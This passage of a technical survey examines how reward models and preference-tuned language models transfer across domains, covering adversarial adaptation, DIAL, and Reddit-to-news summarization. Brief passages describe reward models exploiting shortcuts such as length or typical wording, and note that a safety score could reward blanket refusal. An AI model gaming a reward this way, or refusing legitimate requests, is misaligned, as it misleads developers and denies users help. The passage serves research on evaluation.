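Both domains are now spread evenly over the range from 0 to 1, so no critic could tell them apart. But every point in that range has one correct label in the source and the opposite label in the target. Any label a classifier gives is wrong in exactly one domain, so its source and target error rates add up to 1. A classifier that fits the source perfectly gets every target example wrong. The Ben-David bound still holds, but λ has risen from 0 to 1.

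A different mapping would have worked. If the extractor replaced each target input $x$ with $2 - x$, the target would also fill the range from 0 to 1, with its labels in the same places as the source's. Adversarial training does not favour this mapping over the bad one, since both leave the critic unable to tell source from target and both allow zero source error. A few labelled target examples would show which mapping is correct.

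Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit that applies whenever the domains have different proportions of each label:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_Y - d_Z)^2$$

The left side contains the source and target errors of any classifier that uses the shared features. $d_Y$ measures how much the label proportions differ between the domains, and $d_Z$ measures how much the features differ. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The limit applies when $d_Y$ is at least as large as $d_Z$. In that case, making the features more alike raises the limit.

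Suppose half of the source reviews are positive but 90% of the target reviews are. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier must call the same share of reviews positive in each. If it calls half of them positive, it gets at least 40% of the target reviews wrong. Calling 90% positive shifts that minimum error to the source reviews, and any share in between splits it, so the two error rates always add up to at least 40 percentage points. The general formula, which also covers imperfect alignment, gives a weaker minimum of about 7 points. The Amazon benchmark cannot reveal this problem because it has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in each domain.

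When Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on three collections of digit images with different label proportions, target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell. Source accuracy improved throughout, so a developer without target labels would have had no signal to stop training.

### What a guarantee requires

The impossibility paper by Ben-David and colleagues showed that a shared labelling rule doesn't make up for a large λ. Adversarial training aims to make the features passed to the rest of the model similar across domains, but this can raise λ, as it would in the example with opposite labels.

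The same paper shows that weighting source examples by their resemblance to the target can be just as risky. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, while all target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The model can use only one cutoff, giving label 1 to every input below it and label 0 to the rest. The best cutoff for the source is 0.7, which gives every target input label 0. Weighting leaves only the source examples above 0.9, and a model trained on those gives every target input label 1. One of these models labels the whole target correctly and the other gets all of it wrong, but telling which is which requires target labels, which are not available in training.

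These are worst cases. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found settings in which unlabelled target data provably reduces the number of labelled source examples a learner needs. They also proved that, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

### DIAL, an adversarial method for reward models

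In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) applied adversarial adaptation to reward models. Their method, DIAL, uses labelled preference pairs from the source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from the target domain. They argue that preferences express concepts that do not depend on the domain, so a reward model should be able to learn those concepts from either domain.

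The model is a pretrained language model with two small additions, or heads. The language model turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers. The reward head turns the embedding into a reward, and the critic head turns it into a different score, $d(x,y)$, for estimating the Wasserstein distance. In simplified form, training solves

$$\min_{\text{model, reward head}} \Big[\, L_{\text{source}} + \alpha \max_{\text{critic}} \big(\bar d_S - \bar d_T\big) \Big]$$

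$L_{\text{source}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the source pairs, and $\bar d_S$ and $\bar d_T$ are the critic's average scores for source and target responses. The critic learns to score source responses as far above target responses as it can. A penalty discourages scores that change too steeply with the embedding, which stops the critic from widening the gap by inflating its scores. The largest gap it can then find approximates the Wasserstein distance. The language model changes its embeddings to shrink this gap while still fitting the source preferences. Wu and Choudhury used a small weight, α = 0.01.

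This loss contains no information about which response target raters would prefer. Researchers hope that once the embeddings overlap, good target responses will lie among good source responses.

### The theorem behind DIAL

Wu and Choudhury offer a theorem in support of the method:

$$\varepsilon_T(r) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(r) + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W(S,T)$$

The error $\varepsilon(r)$ is the average probability that the reward model $r$ gives to the wrong choice. $K$ limits how steeply the reward can change as the prompt or response changes, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the domains. The comparable theorem by Shen and colleagues has a third term on the right-hand side, λ, which is missing here.

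In the proof, Wu and Choudhury define a single true reward function for both domains, which assumes that source and target raters would agree about any given pair of responses. If target raters would reverse 20% of the source raters' choices, the theorem does not apply, however similar the two sets of text are.

The inequality can fail even when one true reward function covers both domains. Suppose source prompts ask for the dose of a medicine for an adult and target prompts ask for the dose for a child, in otherwise identical words. The two possible answers are a large dose and a small one, and the true reward function prefers the large dose for adults and the small dose for children. A reward model that always scores the large dose 4 points higher has a source error of 0.02 and a target error of 0.98. Yet the distance between the domains can be as small as the difference between "adult"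 and "child" in the prompt, so the right-hand side of the inequality can be close to 0.02. The theorem is therefore false as stated. The proof fails because it replaces the error with a formula that no longer depends on which response was better. Restoring λ would fix the theorem, since no reward model that changes so gradually could score the correct answer higher for both kinds of prompt.

The theorem also uses the distance between the two domains' prompts and responses as text, whereas DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings. Training cannot change the text, so it doesn't reduce the distance in the theorem. One could restate the theorem for embeddings, but then aligning them might raise λ, as in the example by Zhao and colleagues.

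### Four experiments

The method can still work in practice even though the theorem is weak. Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with Gemma-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, in four settings. The first three rows of the table show accuracy on preference pairs, averaged over the datasets in each setting. The last row shows the correlation between rewards and human grades.

| Source and target | Source only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
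|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites of Reddit answers to the original posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Short fragments of student essays to whole essays | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.857 |

The translation results are the strongest evidence for the method. Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on nine target datasets, covering three Reddit forums in three languages. It beat the source-only baseline on eight and equalled or beat the model trained on target labels on seven. Continued language-model training on the target text, the idea behind UDALM, averaged about 61.7%, which was no improvement. Karouzos and colleagues had found the opposite ranking of the two approaches on Amazon reviews.

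The Korean, Thai and Chinese data were machine translations of the English data and kept the original preference labels, so the preferred answer stayed the same even if Korean readers would have chosen differently. The noisy-text experiment has the same limitation, because a language model produced the formal version by rewriting the original posts. Both experiments test whether a reward model can cope with input shift when the labelling rule is fixed, and DIAL clearly helped with that.

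Training on translated data is simpler than DIAL and worked about as well. The "target labels" in the first row are the English labels, so a developer with translation software could train that model without asking any new raters. A model trained on the English and translated pairs together did better than both DIAL and the first-row model, averaging about 67.9%.

The safety experiment drew its source and target from the same dataset, so it tested learning from very few labels more than adapting to a new domain. The near-perfect ceiling suggests that preferred and rejected responses differ in some obvious way. If they form two clear groups, ten labelled examples may be enough to identify which is which, and unlabelled responses can then show the boundary between them. The gain still depended on which ten examples were used. Accuracy rose only from 82% to 85% with one set, but from 86% to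 97% with another.

The essay experiment is the only one of the four in which people graded the source and target material separately. The source texts were parts of arguments, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, about 10 to 100 words long, and the target essays were about 200 to 600 words long. DIAL closed about 18% of the gap between the source-only correlation and the ceiling. Most of that gain did not require target essays. A baseline that also trained the model to write the preferred source responses reached a correlation of 0.567, and its difference from DIAL was well within the variation between runs. On rank correlation, which considers only the order of the essays, this baseline scored slightly higher than DIAL (0.562 to 0.556).

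Wu and Choudhury suggest that the two kinds of text were too different to align. A change in the labelling rule is at least as plausible an explanation. A grader can judge a rebuttal by whether it answers an objection, but has to judge an essay partly by how its arguments fit together, and no fragment contains that information. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Wu and Choudhury evaluated models every 1,000 training steps but don't say whether they used source or target labels to choose which version to report. The choice of labels could matter because target accuracy can rise and then fall during adversarial training. They also adjusted DIAL's settings in two of the experiments to keep training stable.

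### Shortcuts, and a target that moves

A further experiment shows both the method's appeal and its weakness. The task was to find the odd one out in a list, such as the apple among four desserts. A reward model trained only on dessert lists can succeed by giving high scores to anything that isn't a dessert, but that rule doesn't help with lists of sauces. Across 20 pairs of food categories, DIAL did better than the source-only model on every pair, with an average accuracy of 56% against 32%. Chance would give 20%.

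Wu and Choudhury describe how aligning the embeddings could fail. Suppose every source list has four fruits and a vegetable, and every target list has four vegetables and a fruit. The model could align the embeddings and still learn to prefer whatever isn't a fruit, which is always right in the source and always wrong in the target. Zhao and colleagues give the same example with numbers instead of food. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data, which should make such a shortcut harder to learn but wouldn't show whether the model had learned one.

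They also used DIAL while training a policy with reinforcement learning. The policy's responses change as it learns, so they treated its latest responses as a new target domain and adapted the reward model after each round. The task was to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous and refuse harmful ones. The policy improved faster than one trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from aligning the embeddings, because the adapted reward model also received extra training on the labelled pairs.

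Aligning the embedding distributions could become a problem as the policy improves. Half of the responses in labelled preference pairs are rejected ones, but after successful training perhaps 90% of the policy's responses are good. If the embeddings had exactly the same distribution in both sets, the rewards would too, and many good responses would get scores typical of rejected ones. The small weight on the critic presumably limits this effect, but increasing the weight to improve alignment would make the effect worse.

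Later work has used invariance in a more targeted way. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) tries to make rewards insensitive to particular shortcuts, which are attributes of a response that predict raters' choices without being the reason for them. Length would be a shortcut if raters preferred longer answers for their content. Someone must decide which attributes the reward should ignore, and that decision contains information about the labelling rule that a domain critic never has. No independent replication of DIAL seems to have appeared by late 2026, but *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) examines other methods in the same setting and explicitly allows for domains with different preference criteria.

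## Preferences learned on Reddit summaries and applied to news

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether preferences about summaries of Reddit posts would carry over to news. They collected about 65,000 comparisons in which hired raters chose the better of two summaries of a post. About two thirds of the posts dealt with relationships. The team trained a reward model on the raters' choices and a policy against that reward model. They then had the policy summarize articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, without collecting any preferences about news.

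Raters scored the news summaries from 1 to 7. The models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters, and the reference summaries came with the articles.

| Source of the news summary | Average rating | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, with example summaries in its prompt | 4.60 | 142 |
| Model trained to imitate Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |
| Policy trained on Reddit preferences | 5.25 | 175 |
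| Model trained to imitate news summaries | 5.40 | 300 |
| Reference summaries | 5.54 | 314 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

Training on preferences transferred to news much better than training by imitation. A model trained to imitate Reddit summaries wrote slightly worse news summaries than a model with no summarization training, while the policy trained on Reddit preferences came close to a model trained on news.

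### The effect of length

The policy's news summaries were as short as Reddit summaries, which the team had limited to 48 tokens (words or word fragments). Longer summaries covered more of an article and tended to get higher ratings. OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the policy beats the reference summaries once length is taken into account.

That conclusion depends on the length used for the comparison. Among the policy's summaries, an extra 100 characters went with a rating 0.87 points higher. If that trend continued up to 314 characters, well beyond the lengths the policy produced, the policy would score about 6.5, far above the references. But among the references, an extra 100 characters went with a rating only 0.14 points higher, so references of 175 characters would score about 5.3, still slightly above the policy. The paper is more cautious than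 the post, and warns that the two sets overlap too little in length for a direct comparison.

The references are also easy to beat. Raters preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary, even after an adjustment for length (5.68 to 5.54). Stiennon and colleagues examined the 20 of 143 articles where this preference was strongest. Thirteen of their references left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. News sites had probably written the references as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline.

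The reward model's own judgements test transfer more directly. The next table shows how often different methods agreed with a rater about which of two summaries by the same model was better.

| Agreement with a rater's choice | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Reward model trained on Reddit | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| Always choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 62.4% |

The reward model agreed with raters about three percentage points less often on news than on Reddit, but raters also agreed less with each other, so most of the drop is probably due to harder comparisons rather than a failure of transfer. However, the reward model's lead over simply choosing the longer summary shrank from 13 points to 4. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a Reddit summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version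 66% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. When people improved a summary by lengthening it, the reward model and human judges preferred the improved version almost equally often.

A reward model could score well above 66.9% on news, the rate at which two raters agreed with each other. A single rater agreed with the majority of several others 74.5% of the time, so a model could exceed 66.9% by predicting the majority view. The team didn't train a reward model on news preferences, so the in-domain ceiling is unknown.

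The labelling rule changed very little in this test. The same team instructed the raters for both domains, and the main difference was that the news instructions gave less weight to smooth sentences and to matching the purpose of the original text. So this is a good result for input shift, like those for sentiment classifiers, but it is little evidence of how a reward model would transfer to raters who want different things.

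### Five preference methods and three pairs of domains

In January 2026, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* revisited Reddit and news with newer models and more methods. Its first author, Constantinos Karouzos, had earlier worked on UDALM, which reached 91.74% accuracy on the Amazon sentiment pairs. Star ratings supplied the correct labels for that work, but summaries have no equivalent, so Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used a language model, GPT-5-nano, as the judge.

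They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Besides the move from Reddit to news, they tested a move from questions on Reddit's engineering forum to questions on its cooking forum. A later version of the paper adds a third move, from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm.

The study compares five preference methods, alongside supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model simply learns to imitate example answers. Two of the five, PPO and GRPO, train a reward model and then improve the policy by reinforcement learning. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The other three methods have no separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the Bradley–Terry loss but calculates the reward from the policy itself:

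$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability of response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of that response before preference training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training therefore increases the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad, and ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred response and adds a penalty that favours it over the rejected one.

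The researchers combined these methods with several adaptation strategies. Source-only models used Reddit data alone. Other models first learned to imitate news references, or a mixture of news and Reddit summaries, and then trained on Reddit preferences. These models had human-written examples from the target domain but no preferences on news. The last strategy was pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model supplied the preferences on news.

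The score is the win rate, the percentage of prompts for which the judge preferred the model's answer to the human reference. The gap is the Reddit win rate minus the news win rate. These are some of the January results for Llama:

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| SFT on news references | 66.20% | 54.90% | 11.30 |
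| SFT on both | 61.56% | 57.31% | 4.25 |
| DPO, Reddit data only | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| PPO, Reddit data only | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |
| GRPO, Reddit data only | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |
| SFT on both, then DPO on Reddit | 87.72% | 68.50% | 19.22 |
| SFT, pseudo-labelled news | 95.70% | 83.37% | 12.33 |
| DPO, pseudo-labelled news | 95.79% | 78.50% | 17.29 |
| GRPO, pseudo-labelled news | 87.16% | 80.19% | 6.97 |

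The paper treats a small gap as a sign of good generalisation, and concludes that DPO transfers poorly while PPO and GRPO transfer well. But with Reddit data alone, these versions of the three methods won nearly the same share of news comparisons, between 58% and 60%. Their gaps differ because their Reddit scores differ. PPO's negative gap mostly reflects a poor result on Reddit, where it did worse than plain SFT. OLMo's results show the same problem with the measure. After DPO on Reddit data, it won roughly 41% of comparisons in both domains, about the same as with no training, so its gap was about one point.

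Differences between methods also depend on training details. A second version of DPO that used only Reddit data won 38.29% of the news comparisons, 20 points less than the version in the table. The two versions differed in whether the model was first trained to imitate Reddit summaries.

Another limitation of the win rate is that it measures the judge's preferences more than adaptation to the conventions of news. A model that learned to write exactly like the news references would win about half of its comparisons with them. The model trained on those references won 54.90%, so by this measure it had already done what it was trained to do. To score much higher, a model has to write summaries that the judge prefers to the news sites' own.

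### Preferring the larger model's answer

In the parsing experiments, pseudo-labelling meant training on a parser's own analyses. Here the labels came from a larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It wrote three summaries of each article, and the researchers marked every one as preferred to the reference summary without first comparing them.

As a check, GPT-5-nano judged 200 of the news pairs and preferred the teacher's summary in 96.5% of them. Since GPT-5-nano also judged the final models, this mainly shows that the teacher would get about 96.5% on the test. A smaller model could get a high score just by copying the teacher.

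Imitating the teacher seems to explain most of the gain. The Llama model that only imitated the teacher won 83.37% of the news comparisons, the best news result in the main experiments. None of the five preference methods improved on this when applied afterwards with the full set of pseudo-labelled pairs. KTO left the win rate almost unchanged, DPO lowered it by about five points, and PPO lowered it to 61.42%. OLMo won 70.54% with imitation alone, and the best preference method, DPO, raised this to 72.26%.

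The Reddit scores support the same conclusion. The imitating Llama model was not trained on any Reddit summaries, yet it won 95.70% of the Reddit comparisons, more than the model trained with DPO on real Reddit preferences. It had learned a way of writing that the judge preferred in both domains.

The researchers also repeated some of the training with a tenth of the teacher's summaries. The news win rate was 83.68% with imitation alone and 84.38% with KTO, both slightly higher than with the full set. In the January version, they conclude that pseudo-labelling works mainly because the data come from the right domain. But the experiment shows only that the amount of data hardly matters. Given how well the model did on Reddit, the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts might have worked on news too.

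Labels assigned this way are especially risky for a reward model. If the teacher wrote the preferred summary in every pair, the reward model could fit the labels just by recognising the teacher's writing, perhaps from an opening such as "The article discusses". PPO's large drop would be consistent with a reward model that learned something like this. This evidence is weak, though, because GRPO also used a learned reward model and lost only three points. The January version also gives two different Reddit win rates for this PPO model, 71.87% and 31.87%.

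### Loss of variety

To measure variety, the researchers had each Llama model write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles. They turned each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how much the summaries of the same article differed. A score of 0 would mean that all 16 had the same meaning.

| Variety of meaning | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit data only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
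| SFT on news references first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Pseudo-labelled news | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The wording of the summaries also became less varied. SFT scored 0.86 with Reddit data and 0.51 with pseudo-labelled data on a measure of how many different short word sequences the summaries contained.

Some of this loss is harmless or even useful. Sixteen summaries of one article should agree, and on a third measure the pseudo-labelled model's summaries contradicted each other less. The paper therefore recommends pseudo-labelling where reliability matters most, and SFT on mixed data or reinforcement learning where varied writing matters.

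The model also wrote about different articles in the same way, which is more worrying. The paper gives three examples, about food fads, a Greek island and football refereeing. In all three, the pseudo-labelled model begins with "The article discusses" and then reports what "the author" argues, advises or describes. This similarity can't show up in the numerical measures, which compare only summaries of the same article, or in the win rate, because the judge sees one of the model's summaries at a time.

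The researchers credit reinforcement learning with preserving variety because the policy explores different responses as it trains. The pseudo-labelled results fit this explanation, since GRPO kept much more variety than SFT, though its win rate was three points lower. But reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve more variety, since PPO was slightly less varied than DPO when both used only Reddit data.

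### Whether the judge favours the teacher's style

The judge and the teacher come from different companies, so the judge was not simply favouring its own writing. It could still favour the explicit, orderly prose that chatbots tend to produce, which would benefit a model trained on the teacher's summaries.

Length could also explain part of the gain. In the paper's three examples, the pseudo-labelled summaries are at least twice as long as the references. The one about the Greek island has 100 words, compared with 50 in the reference and 35 in the summary from the model trained with DPO on Reddit preferences. The judge was told that summaries should be concise, but the human raters in 2020 also had instructions and still tended to score longer news summaries higher. Those raters also found real faults in the references, so a complete summary could be better than the reference for reasons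 other than length. Separating these explanations would require human comparisons of similar-length summaries from different models, but the study has no human ratings of its summaries.

The later version includes a human check of the judge on the engineering and cooking questions. Three volunteers per forum compared 60 pairs of answers. Excluding ties, each volunteer agreed with the judge on 62% to 80% of the pairs. The volunteers agreed with each other on 69% of the engineering pairs and 77% of the cooking pairs, so the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

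This is modest support. Two raters can often agree by chance if both usually choose the same kind of answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The volunteer who agreed with the judge on 80% of the cooking pairs had a kappa of only 0.30. The volunteers also didn't need to know anything about engineering or cooking, so the check can't show whether a cook would agree with the judge.

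The judge missed at least one difference between the two forums. When asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a Llama model trained on engineering preferences answered that the vegetables stop dripping fat from smoking or catching fire. Models also trained on cooking answers gave responses about stock, gravy and mirepoix. The judge considered both kinds of answer helpful. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras suggest that such judges give too much credit for structure and confidence and too little for a style that suits the forum. Small gaps between engineering and cooking may therefore partly reflect the judge's failure to detect differences between them.

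Pseudo-labelling also helped less consistently on cooking. Imitating the teacher gave Llama a win rate of 76.04%, compared with 64.94% for imitating real cooking answers. For OLMo, the two figures were 66.74% and 66.68%.

On the cybercrime and violence pair, an answer counts as safe if an automatic moderation system doesn't flag it as harmful, so a model that refused every request would do very well. The teacher was instructed to decline harmful requests firmly while still offering useful information. A model that copied it would learn to refuse more often, but might or might not learn to offer the useful information. The study doesn't measure refusals or helpfulness separately on this pair, so a higher safety score could mean better judgement or just more refusals. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous would help distinguish the two, as it did for the reward models that Tanwar and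 Atanasova tested.

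## Reward models moved between preference datasets, raters and languages

In the 2020 experiments with Reddit and news summaries, the same team instructed all the raters. Developers who use public preference data can't assume this. Several public datasets record which of two answers is more helpful, but different organisations chose the prompts, answers and raters. Le and colleagues tested how well a reward model trained on one of these datasets predicts the preferences in another, without training on any data from the second.

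The study used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The helpfulness preferences came from crowdworkers in Anthropic's dataset, mostly from specialists in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, and from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback.

The study was mainly about weak supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. This setup stands in for a future in which people can't reliably judge what AI systems produce. Le and colleagues split each training set in half. They trained a small teacher model on the true labels in one half, then used it to label the other half. They trained a larger student model, with about 8 billion parameters, on the teacher's labels alone.

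Models that did well on the source dataset often did poorly on others. With Llama models and HelpSteer3 as the source, the student agreed with 75.7% of HelpSteer3's labels, slightly more than its teacher (74.0%). On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the student scored 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

The teacher's mistakes were only a small part of the problem. The table shows the larger Llama model's accuracy when trained on true labels.

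| Training data | Anthropic | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18 points lower on Anthropic's data than on its own. About 7 of those points reflect the greater difficulty of Anthropic's comparisons, since even a model trained on Anthropic's labels got only 72.6% right. The other 12 or so come from changing datasets.

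Across all 24 transfers, the students scored an average of 6.4 points below a model trained on the target's true labels. With true source labels, they would still have scored 5.2 points below it, so the weak labels account for only about 1.2 points of the gap. The 5.2-point gap is an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

The harmlessness figure is low partly because a Llama model trained on one dataset, RAIL, did better on another, PKU-SafeRLHF, than a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. It got 96.5% of the pairs right, compared with 89.3%. The paper doesn't explain this odd result, but perhaps the PKU training labels are noisier than the test labels. On RAIL, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored ten points below the one trained on RAIL.

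### Gains relative to a weak teacher

Research on weak supervision usually reports the "performance gap recovered", the share of the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on true labels that the student closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

One student in the study, a Qwen model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with a method that rewards confident predictions, has a PGR of 1,537.5%. Its teacher scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05% and the student 89.20%. The PGR is so large because it divides the student's gain of 1.23 points by the gap of 0.08 points between the teacher and the ceiling. That gap is much smaller than the variation between training runs, so another set of runs could easily have produced a negative PGR.

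The same student scored 0.39 points below its teacher on Anthropic's harmlessness data. That difference is also within the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that transfer does harm. The student's results do show why a ratio with a tiny denominator should not be used to choose a reward model.

Le and colleagues therefore also report plain differences in accuracy between student and teacher, on the source and on each target. Their net transfer score is the gain on the target minus any loss on the source. For example, with one method, a student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic's data but trailed it by 15.67 points on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.72. Subtracting the loss is sensible for a developer who needs the model in both domains, but a developer who only cares about the target can ignore it.

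### Keeping features close to the pretrained ones

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset was distorting useful pretrained features, as Kumar and colleagues had described for fine-tuning in general. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training. It adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the average squared distance between the student's final-layer features and those of the frozen copy:

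$$L = L_{\text{teacher labels}} + \lambda\, \lVert H_{\text{student}} - H_{\text{pretrained}} \rVert^2$$

The student can still learn the teacher's preferences, but a penalty discourages large changes to its features. A small penalty weight, λ = 0.0001, worked best of the three tested. The extra pass through the frozen model added about 14% to training time.

For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 54.4% to 61.2%, and it also helped on HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. Penalizing changes to the model's parameters instead of its features worked slightly better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but much worse on Anthropic's data. When Le and colleagues had the reward models choose the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts, the HelpSteer3 student chose correctly 48.9% of the time with ANCHOR and 45.2% without it.

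ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods, but many of these count the same result twice, because the net transfer score equals the target gain whenever the student doesn't lose accuracy on the source. The average shortfall on new datasets is more informative, and ANCHOR reduced it from 6.4 points to 5.5. With true source labels the shortfall is still 5.2 points, so ANCHOR removed most of the loss caused by weak labels but little of the loss caused by changing datasets.

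Its clearest failure was with Qwen models moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's data. The student scored 56.8%, below its small teacher's 59.4%, and changing the strength or position of the penalty did not fix this. The larger Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels also scored below the small teacher, at 58.4%, so better supervision on the source probably would not have helped.

### Shortcuts and surface wording

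An older study gives one reason why high source accuracy can mislead. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of source and target datasets to test whether reward models learn to judge how well a response follows instructions. Transfer looked impressive at first. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge answers about Python programming got 84% of comparisons right on questions about American history.

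Other tests separated following instructions from sounding like an ordinary helpful answer. In a simplified example, a user asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that a reply in capitals would earn $100. On prompts like this, reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient reply higher. Clymer and colleagues compared the LLaMA reward model with a rule that picks the response that is more probable under the pretrained model. Across the target datasets, the reward model agreed with this rule 70% of the time and with the correct label only 66%.

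In ordinary training data, the response that follows the instructions is usually also the one that reads most like typical good text. A reward model could learn to favor either quality and still match the labels, so its accuracy on that data cannot show which one it learned. Clymer and colleagues collected 15 difficult transfers in the GENIES benchmark, and even the best of seven training methods scored near or below chance on six of them. They chose the transfers because models did badly on them, so the results do not indicate how often transfer fails. Current models are much stronger than those in the 2023 study, but larger models in that study did better only on the transfers that were not designed to expose shortcuts.

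How a reward model calculates its reward also affects how it transfers. Explicit reward models have a separate scoring layer, while implicit ones, as in DPO, use the language model's own probabilities. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same data and loss.

In a small experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned this preference perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still got every pair right, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right, far below the 50% or so expected if they had just failed to recognise the new wording. Training an implicit model to make "yes" more probable takes probability away from other words that could appear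 in its place, such as "sure", so training on one way of agreeing can lower the reward for another.

The next table shows average accuracy in larger experiments.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
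| Mathematics | The same mathematics dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models did better than implicit ones on new wording, but worse when moved from general chat to mathematics and code. They do not explain the second result. Training on mathematics did not help either kind with chat and code, although both scored 97% on mathematics.

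Lower accuracy on a new helpfulness dataset is not enough to show that its raters wanted different things, because the answers differ too. HelpSteer3's preferred answers average 389 tokens and Anthropic's average 56. Explicit reward models also lost accuracy when answers were reworded or translated. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the UltraFeedback responses and the original labels stayed in place, accuracy fell by nearly nine points. Some of that drop may be because a rewrite can repair a bad answer. Still, a change in wording alone may lower accuracy about as much as the average move between helpfulness datasets.

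### What the raters had to judge

The labelling procedures are better evidence on that point. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how they collected NVIDIA's dataset and compare it with earlier ones. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each response on four criteria. One way to turn these scores into preferences is to average them, as *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) does.

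| | Judges | Judgement | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers | Which of two answers is better | The choice |
| HelpSteer3 | Three to five people per pair, with specialists for science, code and languages | How much better one answer is, on a six-point scale | Average of the three ratings that agree most |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness | Comparison of average scores |

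Raters might choose differently between two answers to a question about when a small town got its railway station. One answer explains that sources disagree and recommends the county archive. The other gives the wrong date along with a lively history of the line. GPT-4 might give the cautious answer 3 for instruction-following, 5 for truthfulness, 5 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness, and the lively one 5, 2, 3 and 4, so the cautious answer would win by an average of 4.0 to 3.5. A crowdworker who doesn't check the date could easily find the lively answer more helpful. NVIDIA encouraged its raters to check facts online, so their verdict might depend on how many of them found the right date.

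HelpSteer3 also has rules for particular kinds of prompt. For code, raters had to consider whether the answer had enough comments and followed an established coding style. A rater could therefore prefer a well-commented function with a minor bug to a short, correct one without comments, while a test that only checks correctness would rank the correct one higher.

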